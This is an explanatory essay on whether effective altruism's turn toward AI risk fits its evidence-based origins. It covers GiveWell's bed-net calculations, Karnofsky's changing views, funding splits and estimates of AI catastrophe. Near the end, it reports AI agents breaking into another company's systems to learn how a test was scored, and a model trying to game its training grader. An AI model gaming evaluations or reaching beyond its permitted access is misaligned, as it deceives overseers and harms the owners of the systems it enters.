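# Is effective altruism's focus on AI risk consistent with its evidence-based origins?

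## What did effective altruism start from, and how much of it is now about AI?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas that asks how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and acts on the answer. It took shape in Britain and the United States in the late 2000s and first became known to the public for ranking charities by cost-effectiveness, the good done per unit of money. Much of its money and attention now goes to AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a global catastrophe through loss of control, accident or misuse. Researchers can test a health programme by comparing villages that receive it with villages that do not, but they cannot use this method to test a programme meant to prevent a single worldwide disaster. Members, funders and critics have argued for years about whether EA can work on such problems without giving up its original reliance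 on evidence.

### GiveWell, Giving What We Can and the bed net

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, two former hedge fund analysts, founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. Karnofsky was looking for the charities that "most cost-effectively helped save lives", according to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation within the movement. Two years later the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the idea as treating charity like a maths problem and working out which causes did the most good per dollar. The pledge was at first to help people in developing countries, but Giving What We Can widened it to include other beneficiaries around the end of 2014.

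The standard example of the method is the insecticide-treated bed net, which protects sleepers from the mosquitoes that carry malaria. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) includes a worked case for Uganda. Buying and delivering a net costs about $4.25. GiveWell assumes that people use 63% of the nets, that 1.8 people sleep under each one, and that 17% of those people are children under five. Dividing the cost by those three numbers gives roughly $22 for each young child who sleeps under a net, so $1 million reaches about 45,000 children. Each net works for about two years. Without nets, malaria and associated causes would kill about 0.64% of these children each year, and nets cut that by an estimated 51%:

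45,000 children × 2 years × 0.0064 × 0.51 ≈ 294 deaths averted

That comes to about $3,400 per death averted. Other funders might have paid for some of the same nets without GiveWell's money, so GiveWell cuts the estimated benefit by 32%, which raises the final cost to about $5,000.

Only part of GiveWell's case for malaria nets rests on trials. The estimate of how well nets protect people comes from a meta-analysis (a pooled statistical analysis) of randomised controlled trials, in which nets cut malaria cases by 45%. GiveWell adjusts that figure for mosquitoes' growing resistance to insecticide, among other things. Other inputs are much less certain. GiveWell assumes that for every death recorded as malaria, malaria indirectly causes another 0.75 deaths, and calls this a highly uncertain best guess. About a third of the modelled benefit in Uganda is higher income later in life, which GiveWell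 infers from two studies of past malaria eradication campaigns and discounts by 70% because it doubts the evidence. Staff members set the uncertainty ranges around the inputs using their subjective judgement. So the original standard already combined experiments for the central causal claim with a good deal of explicit guesswork about the rest.

GiveWell (2021) currently estimates that it costs $5,500 to save a life through nets. This figure, from a methods page last updated in November 2025, is an average over grants from 2022 to 2024, rounded up to the nearest $500 to avoid suggesting false precision. Each net costs about $6. Estimates for GiveWell's three other top charities run from $3,500 to $4,500 per life saved. GiveWell thinks the $1.45 billion it directed to its current top charities from 2009 to 2024 will save about 340,000 lives.

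GiveWell's public estimates of the cost of saving a life have risen considerably. An early blog post estimated one life saved for every 70 to 300 nets, or around $500 to $2,000 per life. *Mass Distribution of Long-Lasting Insecticide-Treated Nets (LLINs)* (GiveWell, 2012) gave a figure just under $2,300. For money it directed in 2020, GiveWell (2021) estimated $4,500 on average. GiveWell's methods changed over this period, so the increase doesn't reliably measure rising costs, but the public could see the estimates become less favorable.

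### Existential risk in the early years

People often describe effective altruism as a movement that began with poverty and drifted towards concern about the end of the world. The author biography on Hachette Book Group's *Toby Ord* gives a roughly similar account of Ord's own work, in which his earlier work on global poverty led to the 10% pledge and he now studies the big-picture questions facing humanity.

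Ord, one of the founders of Giving What We Can, was already thinking about extinction, and about the limits of evidence on it, before he launched the 10% pledge in 2009. In 2006 he published a paper with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who did most to define existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. That paper was about bias in judgements about human enhancement, so it shows that they knew each other more than that they shared a cause. The stronger evidence is from 2008, when Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg circulated *Probing the Improbable*. It used the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth to examine how to reason about very small probabilities of very large disasters. They argued that when an expert calculates a tiny risk, the chance that the calculation is wrong may matter more than the result.

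GiveWell also encountered the idea of AI risk early but was less receptive. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) says he first came across it in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. Some of it intrigued him and some of it made no sense to him, though he later changed his mind and became an advocate of funding the work. Some of the people he met preferred to give to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation in Berkeley that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In an edited email conversation published by MIRI (2014), Karnofsky said his exchanges with them had been frustrating. He wished they had told him that GiveWell was a product offering "commoditized giving opportunities to uninformed donors", and that they knew enough to choose for themselves. He added that GiveWell had tried to explain this about itself in 2009 and, he thought,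 in 2007.

If GiveWell asked for strong public evidence because its customers were strangers who could not investigate for themselves, then the demand was part of a service for a certain kind of donor, not necessarily a rule about what anyone may reasonably fund. One could reply that the demand for evidence drew most people in, whatever GiveWell privately thought it was for.

By 2022, journalists were describing concern about AI and evidence-based philanthropy as both part of the movement from the start. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* traced the movement to the philosopher Peter Singer's utilitarianism, Bostrom's work on threats to humanity, MIRI's early research and the fashion for evidence-based philanthropy. In *Transcript Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, Klein spoke of the movement's "dual and sometimes warring impulses" and said Karnofsky best represented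 both. But AI's early presence in the movement doesn't show that it was prominent. For years the movement presented itself to newcomers through bed nets, and people who signed the 2009 pledge promised money to the global poor.

### William MacAskill from 2015 to 2025

MacAskill's books and posts are the best single record of how the public message changed. *Doing Good Better* (2015), his introduction to the movement for a general audience, opens with a children's roundabout that was supposed to pump water in African villages and mostly failed. He contrasts it with the economist Michael Kremer's randomised trials of school programmes in Kenya to show why programmes should be tested. The same book also has a chapter on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. MacAskill applies it where no trial is possible, such as to the chance that one vote decides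 an election or that an Oxford graduate who goes into politics reaches high office. He argues that a small chance of a large effect can beat a sure thing. His survey of causes at the end of the book includes global catastrophic risks alongside extreme poverty and factory farming. The book therefore already contained the principle that would later justify spending on AI, although its most memorable examples were about deworming and water pumps.

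MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argues for longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. MIT Technology Review reported that he describes in the book how he went from doubting longtermism to believing in it. The dangers he sets out include AI systems that seek power and authoritarians who use AI to lock in their ideology permanently.

In October 2025 he went further, proposing in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) that EA make the transition to a world with AGI a major part of its mission. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) He wrote that AI safety groups, an offshoot of EA, were often displacing EA groups on university campuses. Some colleagues regarded EA as a legacy movement that could wither without much loss, and others wanted it to return to global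 health, animal welfare and effective giving. MacAskill called his proposal a "third way". He suggested that neglected questions such as the welfare of AI systems, AI-enabled coups and AI-driven persuasion take up perhaps 30% or more of the movement's teaching and about half of its online public debate. Work on global health and animals would continue.

He also denied that he had changed sides, saying "I haven't switched my focus away from EA at all." He describes AI as less a cause than a set of predictions about the world, which matter to almost any cause, including global development. On this view, a person who applies the movement's principles to a changed world should expect their priorities to change. The position is coherent, and *Doing Good Better* gives it some support. But it assumes that the predictions are good enough to act on, which the trials he praised in 2015 cannot help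 establish.

### Where the money goes

The largest funder associated with the movement is Coefficient Giving, which grew out of GiveWell and was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. MIT Technology Review reported that Open Philanthropy had directed a total of $260 million to AI risk by 2022. It now spends more than that on AI risk in a year.

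Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), a hostile article whose main charge is that the money circulates among insiders, used a public database of EA grants to break down the 2025 total. It put nearly $490 million of about $840 million (58%) under "long-term and existential risk", most of it for AI safety, and about $150 million (18%) under global health and development. The funder's own total is higher. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported over $1 billion for the year, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Without that outside money, the total is close to the database's, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the database mostly misses grants made with other donors' funds. If none of the missing $160 million or so went to long-term risk, that category's share falls to about 49%, and if all of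 it did, the share rises to about 65%. In either case, it was the largest category by a wide margin.

"Long-term and existential risk" is also broader than AI. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives separate figures for the two fields, which can be compared with the money the same funder has set aside for GiveWell's recommendations.

| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity | GiveWell's recommendations |
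|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | $100 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | $100 million |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | over $150 million part-way through the year | $1 billion allocated |

On these figures, AI safety received about a third of the 2025 total. The 2024 and 2025 figures in the GiveWell column come from GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), which spreads a three-year, $300 million commitment evenly across the three years.

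The last row makes it harder to argue that effective altruism has abandoned its origins. In December 2025 the funder promised GiveWell's recommendations $175 million for the following year, which it expected to be a little over 10% of its giving (GiveWell, 2025). In July Coefficient Giving raised the sum almost sixfold and called the increase a one-off surge (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). In August it announced the largest grant in its history, $276 million, including $64 million from GiveWell, for some 90 million bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Coefficient Giving, 2026). GiveWell expects the nets to avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026), published on 30 November, brings the total for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion.

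Allocated money still has to be granted, however. By the end of November, Coefficient Giving had made 30 grants on GiveWell's recommendation in 2026, worth about $373 million, while it had committed $352 million to AI safety in August alone. The health budget also depends partly on beliefs about AI. The funder's main reason for the July increase was that it expected to have more money in future, much of it dependent on volatile assets, and the chief executive's letter names the AI boom as a likely source of new philanthropy. A secondary reason was that advanced AI, if all goes well, might make the world so rich that the poor need less help later, which favours spending on them now. In October, the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that the funder had promised to pay for nets out of its stakes in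 AI and biosecurity ventures.

Counting one funder also leaves out tens of thousands of smaller donors. GiveWell directed $427 million in its 2025 reporting year, and only $128 million of the money it used for grants came from Coefficient Giving. Adding the other roughly $299 million to the $150 million in Jacobin's count brings global health to about $450 million, a little less than the $490 million for long-term risk. The sum is rough, since the reporting years differ, it omits other donors to AI safety, and many people who give through GiveWell would not call themselves effective altruists. But whether the movement seems to have left global health behind depends heavily on which donors one counts.

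### What members and organisations put first

Funding reflects the decisions of a few rich people, so it is a poor measure of what most members think. In the EA Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, respondents rate causes on a five-point scale from deserving no resources to deserving top priority. Global poverty was clearly ahead in the mid-2010s, but AI risk had caught up by the 2022 survey. Several thousand people answer in a typical round, but they are volunteers who mostly hear of the survey through the movement's own channels, so it largely misses people who drifted away when the emphasis changed. The averages also hide that the most involved respondents tend to favour AI risk and other long-term causes more than the less involved do.

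80,000 Hours has changed most visibly. It had ranked AI among the most pressing problems for years, and in 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. This affects which careers newcomers hear about first, but not what existing members do or where they donate.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences and online forum, has instead described its approach as "principles-first" since 2024, meaning that it promotes a way of choosing among causes rather than a single cause. This description doesn't show how much of a conference programme is about AI. MacAskill supports the approach but worries that in practice people use it as cover for promoting the same old list of causes. A critic of the AI focus could worry instead that talk of neutral principles hides a decision already made to focus on AI.

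### Three meanings of "consistent"

People who argue over whether the movement has kept faith with its origins often have different things in mind.

Effective altruism started partly from a goal. GiveWell's stated mission is to help people in need as much as it can by finding the most cost-effective ways to save and improve lives, and Giving What We Can asked its members to give where the money would do the most good. If the commitment was to do the most good per dollar, changing causes is consistent with it as long as the new cause really does more good. It would be inconsistent to fund AI work while believing that bed nets do more good. This is still open to dispute, because "people in need" is a narrower group than everyone who might ever live.

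Another complaint concerns whether AI safety grants have to meet the same standard of proof as grants for nets, which had trials behind the main causal claim and a cost per outcome that others could recompute. GiveWell's own practice is looser than that. In 2025, for the first time, most of the money it directed (71%) went to programmes other than its top charities, including research, policy change and young projects with less evidence behind them. GiveWell attributes the shift to what its top charities needed that year and says its view of their quality has not changed. Still, it estimates cost-effectiveness for most of what it funds, and it can later count nets, vaccinations or deaths.

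The remaining sense of "evidence-based" is openness to checking and correction. GiveWell publishes its reasoning, and it has conceded that it paid too little attention to whether its past predictions about malaria nets came true. It now reviews some grants two or three years after making them. A funder of AI work could fall well short of GiveWell's standard of proof and still follow this practice by stating in advance what a grant should achieve, publishing what happened, and moving the money elsewhere if the results are poor.

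## Why did a co-founder of GiveWell first reject AI risk charities and later fund them?

In GiveWell's early years, Holden Karnofsky argued against the kind of reasoning that led people to fund AI risk charities. By 2016 he was directing a much larger budget towards the same cause. He wrote down his reasons both times, so readers can check what changed.

### The 2011 argument about rough estimates

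Karnofsky set out his early view in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He criticised donors who multiply a string of guesses to get a value per dollar, admit that the result is very rough, and then treat it as the expected value because it is as likely to be too low as too high. One of his examples was an argument by Will Crouch (later MacAskill) of Giving What We Can that a deworming charity would still look excellent even if a quarter of its spending achieved nothing. Another was the claim that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, since "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

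Karnofsky objected that this method doesn't account for the strength of the evidence. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars would outrank one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, avoids the problem by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66 to each beer's real ones. Under that rule, three five-star reviews produce a score of 3.97, and 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce 4.70.

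Bayesian adjustment applies the same idea to charities. It pulls a rough estimate back towards what one believed beforehand, and pulls harder the less reliable the estimate is. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the formula for Karnofsky. Suppose that one's prior, meaning one's belief about how much good an action does before looking at any estimate, is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an estimate X has an error with standard deviation s, its adjusted value is:

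X / (s² + 1)

With an error of 1, a claim of 10 shrinks to 5. But when an estimate is a pile of guesses, the true value could easily be zero or twice as high, so the error is about as large as the estimate itself. Setting s equal to X gives:

X / (X² + 1)

Now a claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. Among claims above 1, larger ones shrink to smaller values.

This was Karnofsky's answer to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff determines what you should do. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm a vast number of people if you refuse. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can name a number big enough to make paying look worthwhile. Even if you assume a 99.99% chance that the threat is empty, the expected value of paying is 0.0001 times the harm threatened, so it grows with the size of the threat.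 In Karnofsky's formula, the value instead falls towards zero as the threat grows, because a bigger claim comes with a bigger error.

However, the result depends on assuming a bell curve. Under a bell curve, the chance that a project is ten standard deviations better than average is less than one in 10²³, so the formula practically rules out such a project before anyone examines it. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results*, a post on the movement's online forum, objected that heavy shrinkage no longer follows if a few interventions are far better than the rest.

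Suppose one project in a thousand is worth 100 and the others are worth nothing. A claim of 100 with an error of 100 then shrinks to about 0.16, roughly sixteen times the bell-curve figure. If further research reduces the error to 20 and the claim is still 100, the adjusted value rises above 99, while the bell curve gives only 0.25. So a donor who thinks huge successes occasionally happen has good reason to investigate strange claims before discarding them. Karnofsky said in reply to similar criticism at the time that a more sophisticated model would probably not change his main conclusions.

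In a dialogue, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell found another limit. People who misjudge the probability of a payoff should often discount their estimates, but only by a finite amount, so a large enough payoff still outweighs the discount. Karnofsky reaches a different answer because he assumes that the error grows with the claim, whereas Russell's mugger can promise a larger payoff without making its probability harder to judge. One of Russell's characters imagines benefactors choosing between nets that prevent fevers and an attempt to build "magical machines" that might help far more people. They should lower their estimate for the machines, but the machines may still be the better choice.

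Karnofsky did not think donors could usually apply the formula, since nobody knows how much good the average charity does per dollar. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) later criticised such proposals as a cure for the optimiser's curse, the tendency for an option to rank first partly because its value was overestimated. Karnofsky preferred openly stated intuition to a formula that left out most of what he knew. He also asked for more evidence when the request was bigger and gave more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis supported, rules of thumb that GiveWell published with the argument.

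In a reply to readers, he said that he aimed to maximise expected value and considered himself risk-neutral in giving, meaning that he would accept a high chance of failure for a large enough success. But he objected to treating shaky estimates as if they were expected values. The objection also applied to health charities, and later in 2011 GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* described serious flaws in a leading source of such estimates for aid programmes.

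### The 2012 objections to the Singularity Institute

In 2012 Karnofsky published a critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. The institute hoped to work out in theory how to give a superhumanly capable AI a safe goal before anyone built one. Karnofsky thought that switching on such a system would have a more than 90% chance of ending badly, even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked the theory. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that nobody could try this one on a small scale first.

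He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. A tool ranks options and leaves the decision to a person, as Google Maps does when it shows routes to a driver, whereas an agent carries out whichever action it ranks highest. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, and complained that the institute had never properly explained why it would not.

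The institute's scenario also required a chain of unlikely steps. AI would have to leap suddenly to general intelligence, in a form that let programmers specify its goals, and theory developed years earlier would still have to apply. Karnofsky saw a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between safe and unsafe goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. He added that the staff had few impressive achievements or endorsements and no clear measure of progress.

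He still called reducing global catastrophic risk a relatively high-potential cause, and suggested that donors who cared about it set money aside for future organisations.

### What changed by 2016

Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky's 2016 personal account, traces much of his early scepticism to his assumption that any topic this important would have a community of qualified people, and that their silence meant they knew of strong counterarguments. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he began to meet people who worked in machine learning. He got the impression that their colleagues had no concrete reasons to dismiss the risks, but were mostly uninterested in them or afraid of looking unserious.

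Karnofsky was most surprised by the reception of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. He had skimmed it before publication and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that aligning AI with human values was a real problem, and the criticisms Karnofsky saw did not persuade him. No researcher he came across used his argument about tools and agents. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

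Karnofsky's prediction had failed, so he had good reason to revise his view of the experts. The failed prediction is weaker evidence about AI itself. If nobody has a good counterargument, one reason for dismissing the risk disappears, but the size of the risk remains unknown.

Progress in AI affected the technical argument more directly. Deep learning trains large networks on data, and reinforcement learning trains systems by rewarding successful actions. Karnofsky came to think that these methods might make agents easier to build than tools, and that people might find it very hard to see how the resulting systems reached their decisions.

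He also came to rely less on feedback loops, in which people try something, see what happens and adjust. He had hoped GiveWell would give charities better feedback. But when his team studied the history of philanthropy, starting with 100 claimed successes, many seemed to have come from something close to the founder's original vision, with little feedback. Bell Labs and the American defence research agency DARPA also seemed to him to have produced great value with little competition or accountability. He rejected the explanation that these were lucky survivors among many failures, because a few very large foundations had so many successes. Still, it is hard to tell from a list of successes how often similar projects fail.

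Karnofsky called his reasons "far from conclusive" and said he would not necessarily think readers who still held his old view were unreasonable. He listed his changing social circle as a minor influence. He still thought that supporting GiveWell's top charities instead of speculative work was highly defensible for people with little time to investigate.

### Hits-based giving and the case for AI

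Also in 2016, Karnofsky described Open Philanthropy's approach as "hits-based giving", which meant funding many projects that would probably fail in the hope that a few very large successes would outweigh the failures. He considered two $1 million grants equally promising if one was certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing, because the expected number of deaths prevented was 500 for both. His historical examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill.

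Strong evidence usually exists only where others have already spent a lot of money, so Karnofsky thought that insisting on it would rule out many of the best opportunities. Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence or defer to expert consensus. It would accept some risk of getting stuck in an intellectual bubble, and would not expect to justify every grant fully in writing. But its staff were to study each field in depth, look for the best counterarguments, disclose relevant relationships to decision-makers and be open about their doubts. If no experts agreed with them, they would treat that as a bad sign.

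Real grants are harder to judge than the two in his example, where the probabilities are given. If the second grant's true chance of success were 1%, it would prevent 50 deaths on average and be a much worse choice than the first. Outsiders also find it hard to check whether a funder has looked properly for counterarguments, whereas anyone can recompute GiveWell's cost per net.

Open Philanthropy chose causes by their importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (how much extra work would help). Karnofsky argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk did extremely well on the first two. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He was only moderately confident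 in that estimate, but much more confident that the chance was at least 1%. He thought it could cause a global catastrophe through misuse or accident, although he did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall. Few organisations worked on the problem, and the only other large private funder he knew of was Elon Musk.

His biggest reservation was that research on a technology that might be decades away could easily be futile. But he had come to think that some technical problems were worth studying already. For example, a system trained to maximise a reward might learn to tamper with the signal that delivers it, and might do so only once it was quite sophisticated, after it had appeared safe in testing. Even if the early research proved useless, funding it could increase the number of people able to work on the problem later.

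Karnofsky's team asked 35 AI researchers to talk and had held 25 conversations when he wrote. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, but a few prominent researchers it thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk. He listed the danger of an echo chamber among his reservations.

### Dividing the money among worldviews

Open Philanthropy put only part of its budget into AI. It practised worldview diversification, dividing its budget among several plausible sets of moral and empirical beliefs instead of giving it all to the one that scored highest. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) gave a numerical argument for this. Suppose that one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, and that spending ten times as much on any one of them only doubles the good done. Splitting the budget evenly produces 5 units of good from the best worldview and 1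 from each of the other nine, or 14 in total, while spending everything on the best one produces only 10.

On these assumptions, diversifying is no longer worthwhile once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. Some advocates of work on the far future claim a much bigger advantage. Karnofsky accepted that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably defeat the argument for diversifying, but given all his uncertainties, including how to model expected value, he tended to see the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable in value. As in 2011, he refused to take enormous estimates literally.

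Coefficient Giving's current statement, *Worldview Diversification*, relies mainly on a different reason, which is that worldviews may involve values too different to compare on a common scale. It names four worldviews, centred on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and animals. The funder accepts that "we will fail to maximize impact by any single standard". It also says that the health worldview generally prioritises evidence, feedback and measurable gains. GiveWell once looked for strong evidence in every charity it recommended, but this funder now prioritises such evidence mainly in one part of its portfolio.

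The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell supports splitting the money but objects to how the funder has divided it. He doubts that there is a good philosophical basis for a worldview that counts only the near-term interests of humans. In *The train to crazy town* (2026), he recommends dividing resources among imaginary agents who each represent a credible moral view. In the discussion under it, he suggests separate budgets for reducing suffering, for reliably increasing humanity's capacities and for high-impact long shots.

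Chappell's scheme puts bed nets and AI safety in different budgets, largely because people disagree about how far to trust explicit expected-value estimates. When he first proposed it, a critic objected that a fund for human capacities might neglect people in extreme poverty and favour those with more ability to contribute. Chappell thought that helping the very poor was cheap enough that the fund would still favour it.

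### Did the 2016 position contradict the 2011 one?

Much of Karnofsky's thinking stayed the same. In 2011 he already wanted to maximise expected value, accepted a high risk of failure and trusted judgement over rough formulas. In 2016 he still rejected the argument that an infinitesimal chance of saving humanity is enough. He had learned that leading researchers on AI risk mostly did not rely on that argument, and expected to be able to defend probabilities of at least 1% or 10% for their key scenarios.

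The 2011 formula can also give a different answer when its inputs change. If history shows that very large successes are less rare than one thought, the prior should assign them a higher probability. If years of investigation make an estimate more reliable, it should move less toward the prior.

But the 10% figure covers only the arrival of transformative AI. Valuing a grant also requires estimating the chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe and how much the grant would reduce that chance. Karnofsky gave no number for the grant's effect, and any estimate of it would probably have an error about as large as the estimate itself. His 2011 formula shrinks big claims with that much error to almost nothing, but his published case for AI does not include this adjustment.

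He also relaxed his standard of evidence. In 2011 he tended to prefer charities with strong evidence and reasonably high estimated cost-effectiveness to those with weaker evidence and much higher estimates. For Open Philanthropy's grants, he gave up that general preference and said openly that his view of what makes a project promising had changed. The two positions are logically consistent, but new facts about AI alone don't explain why he moved from one to the other.

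### How the bet looks in 2026

Halfway through Karnofsky's 20-year forecast, the 10% chance he gave to transformative AI by 2036 looks low. His 2012 guess that advanced AI would work mainly as a tool also looks wrong now, since companies sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

The evidence that the problem is real has become much stronger. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents had worked together to break into another company's systems during a test, apparently in large part to learn how the test was scored. Google's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model described rare attempts to game its grading during training, although the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage. Both cases resemble the reward tampering that Karnofsky described in 2016 as a future possibility. Because capable systems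 now behave this way, researchers can try safety methods on them and get some of the feedback he found missing in 2012. They still cannot safely test whether a method would work in a system able to cause a global catastrophe.

It is hard to tell whether the grants have reduced the danger. More people now work on AI safety, which was one of Karnofsky's main aims, but that measures effort more than results. Systems still misbehave after a decade of funding, and nobody knows how they would behave if the money had gone elsewhere. In 2016 Karnofsky had already said that the funder would more likely than not have no impact in AI, and warned that it would struggle to judge its own record. He hoped that backing perhaps ten very different causes would produce at least one visible success. But if each had an independent 10% chance, there would be a 35% chance of no successes, so even total failure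 would be weak evidence that the approach was unsound.

In 2016 Karnofsky guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a field such as AI risk, and that returns would diminish strongly beyond that. The funder now expects to spend over $1 billion on AI safety in 2026. The field can absorb far more money than it could in 2016, but Karnofsky's estimate does not support spending at this level.

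The most disputed grant is the $30 million over three years that Open Philanthropy recommended for OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit. Karnofsky joined its board as part of the deal, and the funder hoped mainly to influence how OpenAI approached safety. Defenders can point out that this gave him a say in what became one of the world's leading AI developers. Critics argue that the grant gave money and credibility to a company that went on to speed up the race to build more powerful systems. Karnofsky had warned in 2016 that it would be easy to do harm in this field. His examples were misleading media coverage, premature regulation and research that leading scientists did not support, and he did not mention the possibility of helping a developer move faster.

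## Can work on AI risk pass a cost-effectiveness test?

### Counting only people alive today

Donors can compare AI safety work with bed nets without assuming anything about future generations. Suppose that $1 billion of spending lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people by 1 in 10,000:

8 billion × 1/10,000 = 800,000 expected deaths averted

$1 billion ÷ 800,000 = $1,250 per death averted

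At roughly $5,000 per life saved, $1 billion spent on nets would avert 200,000 deaths. AI safety work therefore breaks even if the same amount cuts the risk by 1 in 40,000. Nets mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person, so the cut would have to be somewhat larger if the comparison used years of life.

Trials support part of the $5,000 figure, and experts have published estimates of the danger from AI, although they disagree widely. But nobody has measured how much a dollar of spending reduces that danger. If $1 billion cuts the risk by only 1 in a million, each death averted costs $125,000. No experiment or historical record shows that 1 in 10,000 is a better guess.

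The share of the risk that $1 billion must remove to break even also depends on how large the risk is. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 10%, the money must remove one part in 4,000 of that risk. If the chance is 1%, it must remove one part in 400, and if the chance is 0.1%, one part in 40. Even if the chance is 10%, Coefficient Giving would have to remove one part in 4,000 every year at its current rate of spending. Karnofsky's 2011 adjustment would also shrink a guess this uncertain towards zero.

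### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6, and the chance of one caused by unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, at 1 in 10. As Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, he thought there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe if it came, which multiply to 10%. This isn't quite the number needed for the calculation above, because an existential catastrophe could permanently ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone.

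Both of Ord's inputs are personal judgements. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers should show only "the right order of magnitude". *Critical review of The Precipice* reproduces a passage in which he acknowledged that the total is very sensitive to the few largest risks, which are among the least well understood. He rated AI the largest, ahead of pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each.

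By 2024 Ord thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. In *The Precipice Revisited* he called the picture for AI mixed and gave no new estimate of the risk. Language models had been trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong, so the difficulty was now to make them act on it. Governments had begun to take the danger seriously, but the largest technology companies had started racing each other.

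In July 2026 he told Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He meant AI that could take over the world and at least double the speed of scientific progress. That is a more demanding milestone than human-level AI, yet he now expects it about eighty years before the date he used in 2020. If he still thinks the chance of disaster is 20% once such AI arrives, his estimate for the century would have to rise above 10%, though he may have changed the 20% figure too.

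Other estimates vary widely. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes extinction or permanently disempowers humanity. In a forecasting tournament the same year, specialists in AI risk gave a median 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave about 2%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that such numbers deserve little weight, because there are no past cases of AI-caused extinction to count and a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that someone can forecast an unprecedented event. A donor still has to act on some belief about the risk, and refusing to fund the work makes sense only if the donor believes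 the risk is low enough.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the main arguments for a high number are weak. He told Jacob Haimes, in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* (2025), that effective altruism and similar movements had shifted hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, away from causes such as saving lives for $5,000 each. If the arguments for existential risk from AI were wrong, he said, much of that money was misspent. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argued that the idea that AI will improve itself until it is vastly more intelligent than people assumes faster growth than anyone has shown to be likely.

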